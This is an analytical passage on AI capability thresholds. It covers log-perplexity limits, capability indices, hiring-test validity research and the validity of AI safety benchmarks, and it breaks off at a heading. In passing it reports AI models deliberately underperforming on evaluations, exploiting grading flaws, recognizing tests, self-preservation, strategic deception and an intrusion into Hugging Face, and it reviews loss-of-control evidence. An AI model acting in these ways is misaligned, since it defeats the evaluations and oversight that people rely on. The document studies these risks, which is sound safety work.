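A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event of probability *p*. The three tokens take 1 + 2 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits to store with A's predictions and 3.84 bits with B's.

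Pachocki thinks that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only make use of it. One reason to believe this is that much text records the results of thinking. A model that can multiply gives a high probability to the correct digits after "417 × 26 =", while a model that has learned only what arithmetic looks like spreads its probability over many numbers. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, the score doesn't require the system to pursue any goal.

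But log-perplexity is an average, so rare skills barely affect it. If one token in 100,000 depends on a dangerous skill, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, its log-perplexity falls by only 0.00002. A low score suggests that a model has learned a lot, but it can't show whether the model has learned that skill.

### OpenAI's figures and proposed limits

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

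| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Next window | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Progress has recently become much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

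Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the next window but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

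These would be limits on superintelligence. They would restrict how far AI exceeds people, since a model at 0.76 has already solved mathematical problems that people had not. They are also stricter than most capability thresholds. A developer that reaches a capability threshold can usually continue once it has added safeguards, but one that reaches a common limit has to wait for research on monitoring to succeed.

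Log-perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It falls when developers improve algorithms or use more computation, whereas a compute threshold counts only computation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that log-perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure it before post-training, when the model has learned only to predict text and is probably less likely to underperform on purpose than a finished assistant.

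### What post-training adds

The most serious objection is that log-perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges this. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to the proposal on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

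| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but hardly at all in log-perplexity. GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet scores below o1 and o3 on the index. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

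OpenAI's safety ratings also changed while log-perplexity was almost flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. At the average rate over that period, log-perplexity would have fallen by only about 0.005 between April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 without a High rating in biology, and July, when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

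A trigger based on log-perplexity would therefore have given OpenAI almost no warning of its first High rating in biology. It would have given more warning in cybersecurity in 2026, because log-perplexity began falling quickly in February, about six months before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra.

A limit could also change what developers do. Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which the model can sometimes get by exploiting mistakes in the grading instead of doing what its developers wanted.

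Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that the limit would hold back AI research for long (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems without crossing the limit.

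### How much progress a limit would allow

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when log-perplexity stays the same. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

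Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after every model's training data ended, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted this equation:

ECI = *a* + *b* × (log-perplexity) + *c* × (release date)

The coefficient *c* estimates how much a model's score rises per year if its log-perplexity does not change. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so *c* equals 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

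If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity would cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown such a limit could cause, because companies could then improve their models only through post-training and longer reasoning.

The equation fits the data well (R² = 0.90), and small changes in method hardly affect the answer. Restricting the sample to one developer can change it more, though 52% stays within the margin of error. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the trend holds for closed models, especially under a limit. The release date also reflects everything that improved over those 18 months, so *c* does not isolate the effect of post-training.

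The sample includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time gain from teaching models to reason. Such a gain can be large, judging by Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart and have nearly equal log-perplexity, but they differ by 22 points, about three times Ivanov's annual figure. The comparison is rough because AECI and ECI may not have identical scales, but another advance of that kind would make a limit much less effective than Ivanov's average implies.

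### Tokens, test data and gaming

Two companies can get different scores from equally good predictions because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total penalty of 1,000 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.625. If companies had to stop when their score fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop.

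A simple solution is to divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI researchers replied that such adjustments are easy, and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. The problem could still affect OpenAI's own graph, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens hold more text and OpenAI made no correction, the graph would understate progress in those years.

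The choice of test data is harder to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration may be an artifact of measurement, since OpenAI tests on code and recent models have trained more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits it has little held-out data. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because the estimate for open models barely changed when he used web text or a mixture of other material instead of code. That does not rule out a problem with OpenAI's data set.

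Nobody can yet compare the companies' published scores directly. Anthropic also tests on its own codebase, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily assemble a shared test set. The body would have to keep the text secret so that developers couldn't train on it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject don't provide for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

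Even with a shared test, it would be hard to judge how much better 0.70 is than 0.76. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero. Shannon estimated the unpredictability of English in 1951 by having a person guess the letters of an unfamiliar passage, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) recounts, but there is no such estimate for OpenAI's code. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 11% if it were 0.20.

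A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler method might work. If a developer took 10% of the probability from every prediction and spread it over thousands of unlikely tokens, log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, for example from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model's first choice of token would almost always stay the same.

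Auditors could look for this by inspecting the training code and by giving the model a little extra training to recover hidden ability. Some cases would be hard to judge, since a developer might have legitimate reasons to change how its model splits text into tokens or to train for something other than predicting the next token. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, which is probably right if outside auditors have full access. If companies score their own models, the measure depends on their good faith.

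Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could make discoveries during a pause without using them, and that capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or someone stole those discoveries. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and could become part of a broader standard, but they prefer measures that also restrict research on better algorithms.

### Capability indices as an alternative

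An index of general capability avoids the largest gap in log-perplexity because it measures the finished model. Epoch AI's index relies on a simple statistical model of benchmark results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks as long as enough other results connect them. Epoch can also replace easy benchmarks with harder ones without restarting the scale.

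An index has its own weaknesses as a trigger. The developer can't get a score until it has finished the model and run many benchmarks, and the score depends partly on which benchmarks are chosen. The model could also underperform deliberately. Like the general factor in studies of benchmarks, the index describes what different tests have in common, so it can miss an unusual strength in virology or in finding software flaws.

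Developers already use general capability to decide which models need extra attention, but OpenAI's August monitoring rule and Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports define it only by comparison with an existing model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more precise. It required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as well as computation, or six months of accumulated improvements in later training. The six-month condition covers much of what log-perplexity leaves out.

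An index could serve the same purpose. For example, a developer could run its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model scored five points above the last one it had tested. Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate that the overall frontier rises 16.6 points a year, so a developer keeping pace with it would run the tests about every three and a half months.

A developer can use more than one measure. If it had required full testing for any model with log-perplexity below 0.89 or an AECI score above 140, GPT-4.5 would have met the first condition, o1 and o3 the second, and GPT-4o neither. Kaplan also favors several measures, including general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

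### Deciding when to test

How accurate a general score must be depends on what a developer does with it. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trigger that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 70% of the rest:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to full testing | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Cleared | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

This trigger is fairly useful for deciding which models to test, because it saves 64 rounds of expensive testing and still selects nine of the ten dangerous models. It is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, since three-quarters of those it selects are harmless. A developer that treated every alarm as proof would put needless safeguards on 27 models. If the developer fully tests the selected models first, those 27 only take up evaluators' time.

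The missed model is the more serious problem, because no later test will catch it. One in 64 cleared models is dangerous, or about 1.6%. If missing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as needless safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, so even a cleared model would be too risky to release without them. The developer should then use a more sensitive trigger. One that caught all 10 dangerous models but cleared only half of the others would send 55 to full testing. The developer would run 19 more tests to find one more dangerous model, which is worthwhile if that model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

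Calculating these figures requires first knowing which 10 models were dangerous. That knowledge has to come from threat models and tests of specific capabilities, because a general score doesn't show how anyone would be harmed. OpenAI has published log-perplexity for only 13 of its models, too few to establish how often a trigger based on it would miss a dangerous model.

A trigger also becomes less reliable as dangerous models become more common. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, the original trigger would send 60 to full testing and clear 40. Five of those 40, or one in eight, would be dangerous, so the developer would do better to fully test all 100.

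## What research on human tests says about predicting performance

A developer that uses a general score to choose models for testing needs to know how well the score predicts danger. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, but they can hire people and see who does the job well. Psychologists have used records of job performance for about a century to measure a test's criterion validity, which is how well its scores predict the outcome that matters. They usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if the score is no help and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Their studies compare tests of general ability with tests of specific knowledge and with trials of the work itself, and AI developers have to choose between similar kinds of evidence.

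### What makes a test valid

In the early twentieth century, psychologists mostly judged a test by its correlation with an outside standard, such as teachers' opinions of their pupils. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why this is often not enough. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but not for showing that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The anxiety interpretation would be more plausible if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims. Establishing construct validity means collecting such results until the rival explanations look unlikely.

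Cronbach and Meehl also describe content validity, which a test has if its questions are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. A spelling test has content validity if its words are drawn at random from those pupils must learn, and no theory of spelling ability is needed. Testers must rely on construct validity when they have neither an adequate criterion nor a complete list of the relevant tasks, or when they must predict behavior in a situation with no track record. All of these conditions usually hold for dangerous capabilities.

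In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick brought the different kinds of evidence together by defining validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. That judgment also considers the consequences of using the test. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which the tester states the intended use, writes out every inference between the score and the decision, and checks the doubtful ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) follow Kane in writing that validity belongs to "a particular interpretation and use of a score".

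On this view, a score can be valid for one use and not for another. A high score on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge in biology could justify starting an uplift study but not keeping a model off the market, because the second decision also requires assuming that the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that validity should simply mean that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In their view, as Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer is a valid test of temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Shoe size correlates with reading ability across a primary school, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but it isn't a valid reading test because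 reading ability doesn't affect the size of a child's feet.

Thresholds are used to make decisions, so Kane's approach is the better starting point. But Borsboom's condition helps predict when a useful score will stop being useful. Once a company can gain by changing a score, it matters a great deal whether the dangerous ability causes the score or only tends to accompany it. Training a model on puzzles, for example, may improve only its puzzle score.

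### Tests of ability, knowledge and the work itself

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring, and their figures became a standard reference. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares these figures with the lower estimates the same team published in 2022. In a structured interview, every applicant is asked the same job-related questions, and in a work sample, the applicant does part of the job. The table's last column shows how much the revised figure varies between settings, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth.

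| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 revision | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

These correlations imply weaker predictions than they may seem to. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and predicts that the one with the higher ability score will be the better worker. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the employer will be right 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51 and 60% of the time with 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses only studies from this century, reports a correlation of 0.22, with which the employer would be right about 57% of the time.

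Sackett and colleagues conclude that tests designed for a particular job usually predict performance better than tests of broad traits. Psychologists describe this as a difference between samples, which are pieces of the behavior that matters, and signs, which are evidence of an underlying trait that should help with it. The pattern has exceptions, since the estimated predictive power of work samples fell the most in the revision and now ranks barely above that of general ability.

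OpenAI's evaluations include both work samples and signs. Its trials on a browser and an operating-system kernel are work samples, and its virology questions resemble a job knowledge test. The test on the SHP2 protein is a sign, because OpenAI uses it as evidence of wider biological understanding. An index of general capability is closest to a test of general mental ability.

Employers rarely rely on one test, so they also need to know how much a test of general ability adds to the other measures they use. Sackett and colleagues calculated this for a combination of six measures, including structured interviews and tests of integrity. Leaving out general ability cut the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the newer ones. If AI models resemble job applicants in this respect, then on the newer figures a general score would probably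 improve predictions only a little for a developer who already has good domain tests.

### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from one statistical correction. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, because nearly all of them are tall. In the whole population it would be a much better guide. Studies of employees have the same problem if the company hired only people with high scores, because the remaining scores are close together and the correlation shrinks. This is range restriction. If the employer hired people on the test itself, researchers can estimate the correlation among all applicants with this formula:

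corrected r = U·r / √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²)

Here *r* is the correlation among employees, and U is the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 if U is 1.5, but only 0.33 if U is 1.1.

Few studies report U, so researchers applied the average from those that did to all of them. Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. The figures for U came mainly from predictive studies, in which an employer tests applicants and measures their performance later. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never used that test to hire them. The range of scores in those studies should have narrowed only slightly, so the large correction exaggerated the correlations. Where Sackett and colleagues had no sound basis for estimating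 U, they made no correction.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the older figure for ability, which came from a test that American employment offices used to advise job seekers. Hunter's correction implied a U of about 1.5. Cucina and Hayes think unemployed job seekers probably resembled the whole workforce, so it was reasonable to compare employees with the whole workforce. They also cite a review that found similar raw correlations in predictive and concurrent studies (0.23 and 0.21), which suggests that range restriction affects both kinds to a similar degree. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* similarly argues that employers use ability tests so widely that many current employees may already have passed one.

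Sackett's team replied to other critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. They support the correction when researchers have the necessary information, but studies often don't report how employers chose their staff. The disagreement continues, with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defending ability tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Without better records of how employers hired these people, the average correlation between general ability and job performance could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.5. This uncertainty matters less for the choice between general and specific tests, because neither the 1998 figures nor the revised ones give a developer a reason to replace domain tests with a general score. General ability predicts performance about as well as job-specific tests on the 1998 figures, and somewhat worse on the revised ones.

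The choice of outcome to predict can matter as much as the correction. Most of these studies use supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes recalculated results that Hunter had collected separately from the employment-office data. They found that ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which an observer watches someone do a task, such as repairing a radio, and checks each step.

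Sackett and colleagues think hands-on tests show maximum performance, what people can do when they are watched and trying hard. Ratings reflect typical performance over months, which also depends on effort. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the difference is so clear, since research participants may not try their hardest. Capability thresholds mainly concern maximum performance, so the correlation with hands-on tests is probably more relevant. That correlation makes general ability look more useful than the 2022 revision does.

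### From ability through knowledge to performance

Hunter also suggested why general ability predicts performance. In his 1983 model, people with more ability learn more about their jobs, and this knowledge makes them better workers. Ability may also help directly, for example when workers face a problem nobody has taught them to solve. But in Hunter's data, job knowledge was the best predictor of performance.

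This is a path model, which splits a correlation into a direct effect and an effect that passes through something else. With all scores standardized, the direct effects are:

effect of knowledge = (r_KP − r_AP · r_AK) / (1 − r_AK²)

effect of ability = (r_AP − r_KP · r_AK) / (1 − r_AK²)

Cucina and Hayes calculate from Hunter's data that the correlation between ability and job knowledge averages 0.50, and the correlation between ability and performance on hands-on tests is almost the same. Suppose both are 0.5 and, for illustration, that the correlation between knowledge and performance is 0.7. Then the direct effect on performance is 0.6 for knowledge and 0.2 for ability. Ability also has an indirect effect through knowledge of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In this example, job knowledge therefore accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 correlation between ability and performance, or three-fifths.

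The calculation assumes that ability leads to knowledge and knowledge to performance, and correlations alone can't prove this. Interest in a job, for instance, could make people both study it and work hard at it. Still, Hunter's causal order is plausible for adults, because their general ability changes little while they learn a new job.

The model fits two other findings. Ability predicts training performance especially well, with a correlation of 0.56 in Schmidt and Hunter's summary, a figure that Sackett and colleagues have not revised. Job knowledge tests also partly measure ability, because people with more ability have usually learned more. Cucina and Hayes point out that an employer who replaces ability tests with knowledge tests is still selecting partly for ability.

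### Experts at the racetrack

Some expertise seems to have little to do with IQ. In 1986 Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker reported a study of 30 men who regularly went to horse races. They classed 14 as experts for their skill at predicting, from the horses' published records, which horses would have the shortest odds when the race began. The experts and the others had almost the same average IQ, about 100.

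Ceci and Liker then asked each man to compare many pairs of horses, and used his answers to infer how he combined facts about the horses. The experts considered more facts and combined them in more complicated ways, so the weight they gave one fact could depend on several others. IQ did not predict who reasoned this way.

Detterman and Spry criticized the study's methods in 1988. The sample was small. Even if 30 people show no correlation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.36, which is more than the revised figure for ability and job performance. Men who found handicapping too hard may also have stopped going to the races, which would have restricted the range of ability among those who remained. The study showed that the experts were good at predicting odds, which depend on what other people bet, but not that they could pick winners.

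The study therefore can't show that ability is irrelevant to handicapping, but it is good evidence that people with average IQs can acquire a complicated skill through long experience. So an average score on a general test does not rule out one exceptional skill.

### Broad tests for broad outcomes

The racetrack study and the hiring research are easier to reconcile when we consider how broad an outcome each one measured. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and that general ability accounts for 30% of the variation in performance on each task, while a separate skill for each task accounts for the other 70%. The table shows how well two perfectly accurate tests would predict performance.

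| Test | Correlation with one task | Correlation with the average of all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Performance on that one task | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Among people with the same general ability, someone who is unusually good at one task is likely to be unusually bad at another. These differences mostly cancel in an average over 20 tasks, so general ability predicts the average very well. They don't cancel on a single task, so a test of that task predicts performance on it much better than general ability does.

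Matching the test to the outcome also improves predictions from personality tests. According to Sackett and colleagues, scores on questions about emotional stability in general correlate at 0.09 with job performance, while scores on questions about emotional stability at work correlate at 0.23. For extraversion, the correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

A working attack on a particular kind of software is a narrow outcome, so a developer should test for that skill. A general score should better predict a broad outcome, such as replacing a whole research staff. But the 0.95 in the example depends on averaging, so a general score is a poorer guide when one weakness, such as a lack of lasting memory, can stop the work.

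Zhu (2026) tested a related idea on AI models in *One Capability or Many?*. The study used 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and tried to predict it from the other 11 benchmarks, using one general factor or three factors. Three factors worked slightly better, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on scores standardized to a variance of 1. The advantage held for the statistical methods that fit best but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

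A structural test gave a different answer, because the four benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor. The predictive test is more useful for setting a threshold, since a developer wants to know what a model will do on a task it has not yet attempted. But Zhu predicted other benchmark scores, and predicting real work or real attacks could be much harder.

### What carries over to AI models

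The correlations from hiring research do not apply to AI models. A correlation of 0.31 describes people in ordinary jobs, and it depends on how those people differ from one another and how they acquire knowledge. Hunter's path from ability to knowledge exists because people have to learn their jobs, whereas a developer can give a model knowledge of a subject by adding training data. The correlation between reasoning and specialist knowledge could therefore be higher or lower in models than in people. Even the same test may measure something different in a model, as when a visual puzzle tests its ability to perceive the image more than its reasoning.

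The biggest difference is that AI developers have no record of catastrophes to use as a criterion. Researchers can't calculate a correlation unless the outcome varies, so if none of 100 models has contributed to a catastrophe, the correlation between their scores and catastrophe is undefined. A single catastrophe would make the calculation possible, but the result would depend almost entirely on one model's score. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that developers can't wait to see severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. They propose choosing capability thresholds in advance and linking each one to a measurable score.

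Successful safeguards would also hide the relationship between test scores and harm. If developers put their best protections on the highest-scoring models, those models might cause no more harm than weaker ones, and the scores would look useless for predicting harm. This resembles range restriction, because decisions based on the test change the evidence about whether it works.

Developers can check tests against intermediate outcomes instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety (2026)* proposes measuring how much a model increases people's ability to do harm, and developers could compare cheaper tests with the results of such uplift trials. In cybersecurity, they could use expert-led attacks on real software or actual incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. None of these outcomes is a catastrophe, so someone still has to use a threat model to justify inferring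 catastrophic risk from them.

Cronbach and Meehl give some reason to think an imperfect criterion can be a good starting point for a test. Psychologists first accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' judgments. As other evidence accumulated, they came to trust the test more than the teachers, and a teacher's complaint about a high-scoring child no longer counted as proof that the test was wrong. A test of laboratory troubleshooting might similarly begin by predicting the results of a few uplift trials and later become more trustworthy than any one of them. But psychologists needed many studies of many children to develop that trust, and AI models change within months.

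Range restriction also affects comparisons of AI models. A developer that compares only the newest leading models will probably find a weak correlation between general capability and dangerous skill, because all of those models have high general scores. Including older and smaller models will raise the correlation, but may do little to show which of the leading models is most dangerous. Developers should therefore report which models they used with any such correlation.

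The principle that a test should resemble the outcome it predicts also applies to AI, because the arithmetic in the 20-task example doesn't depend on whether the test-takers are people. The arithmetic does assume that different tasks require partly separate skills. The strong general factor in AI benchmarks makes general scores more useful, but Astra's uneven safety ratings suggest that the skills are still partly separate.

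### Checking the validity of AI safety tests

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI safety tests, with discouraging results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68% use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Only 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The review calls many benchmarks "proxy-of-a-proxy" measures, because their designers first reduce an idea such as safety to a set of scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number.

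Some of these numbers combine several attributes. Stewart and colleagues applied Borsboom's definition to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. If a single tendency to refuse caused the scores, one statistical dimension should be enough to predict which of 81 models refuse which of 398 requests. But prediction error (log-loss) fell from 0.322 with the best one-dimensional statistical model to 0.258 with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A model that reliably refuses to copy a book may therefore be less reliable when someone asks for help with an attack.

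Similar names can also hide large differences between tests. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of them on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. On R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, it correctly recognized only 4% of the harmless records. These are different skills, so the disagreement doesn't make either benchmark invalid, but a developer can't use one in place of the other. (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure (2026)* examines 56 benchmarks for the same two properties, agreement between tests of the same thing and separation between tests of different things.)

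R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between judging danger and avoiding it. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A developer that checks a proxy evaluation against only a handful of its own models could easily draw a similarly false conclusion.

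Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what it does when it has tools. A questionnaire might state in a few sentences that the model is about to be replaced and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent would have to notice from a mass of emails and files that it was about to be replaced, and would have many more possible actions. Their argument concerns what models tend to do, not what they can do, so it does not apply to most capability thresholds. It does matter for Anthropic's sabotage threshold if a developer uses such answers to argue that a capable model is safe.

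*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic review of evidence on loss of control. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers separately rated each study for construct validity, content validity and external validity, which is how far its results apply outside the test. They left out criterion validity because no accepted standard exists for these properties. The table shows their overall judgments and how these change if the raters are stricter or more generous.

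| Property | Studies | Judgment | Stricter rating | More generous rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a goal mislearned in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
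| Exploiting flaws in rewards | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies cover more than one property. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations, and is not an estimate of probability. Two METR studies support the judgment on agency, but Uuk and colleagues rated the construct validity of one as insufficient. They also note that success at programming and other technical tasks does not show that a model can carry out a dangerous project.

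The judgments depend heavily on the scoring rules. A study that receives "insufficient" on any one kind of validity counts as speculative, however good it is otherwise. The rating for situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, changes from highly implausible to weakly plausible depending on how strict the raters are. Situational awareness is difficult to judge because a model may recognize a public benchmark from having memorized the questions, without understanding that someone is testing it.

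The evidence is also old, since Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review therefore can't show that current models lack situational awareness or the ability to replicate themselves. It may also favor striking positive results, because the researchers prioritized influential work. They note that this bias would make the evidence look stronger than it is, yet they still rate most of it as weak.

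External validity is the hardest problem to fix. None of the studies received the top rating for it, and Uuk and colleagues think a high rating may be impossible for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model could escape and copy itself across the internet would have to give it a real chance to do so. If a safety framework required evidence this realistic before adding safeguards, its threshold might never take effect, however capable the models became.

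## Whether knowledge should count toward a threshold

A model may answer a question about a virus by reasoning or by recalling something from its training data. Recall counts for little under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but safety frameworks treat the two alike. The difference matters most in biology, where much of what a novice lacks is specialist knowledge.

One argument for leaving knowledge out of a threshold is that knowledge is stored skill, so a high score may show only that the developer collected a lot of text. Another is that much of this knowledge is public, so a model that repeats it gives an attacker nothing new. The argument for counting knowledge is that the harm doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

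Chollet's premise about stored skill is often true, but it concerns how well a score predicts performance on new tasks, not how much harm the model can do. It justifies writing new questions, as OpenAI did for Astra, but not ignoring what the model knows.

Under a threshold based on uplift, which counts only what the model adds, the argument for counting knowledge depends a lot on how much of the relevant knowledge people can already get and use.

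### A proposal to set knowledge aside

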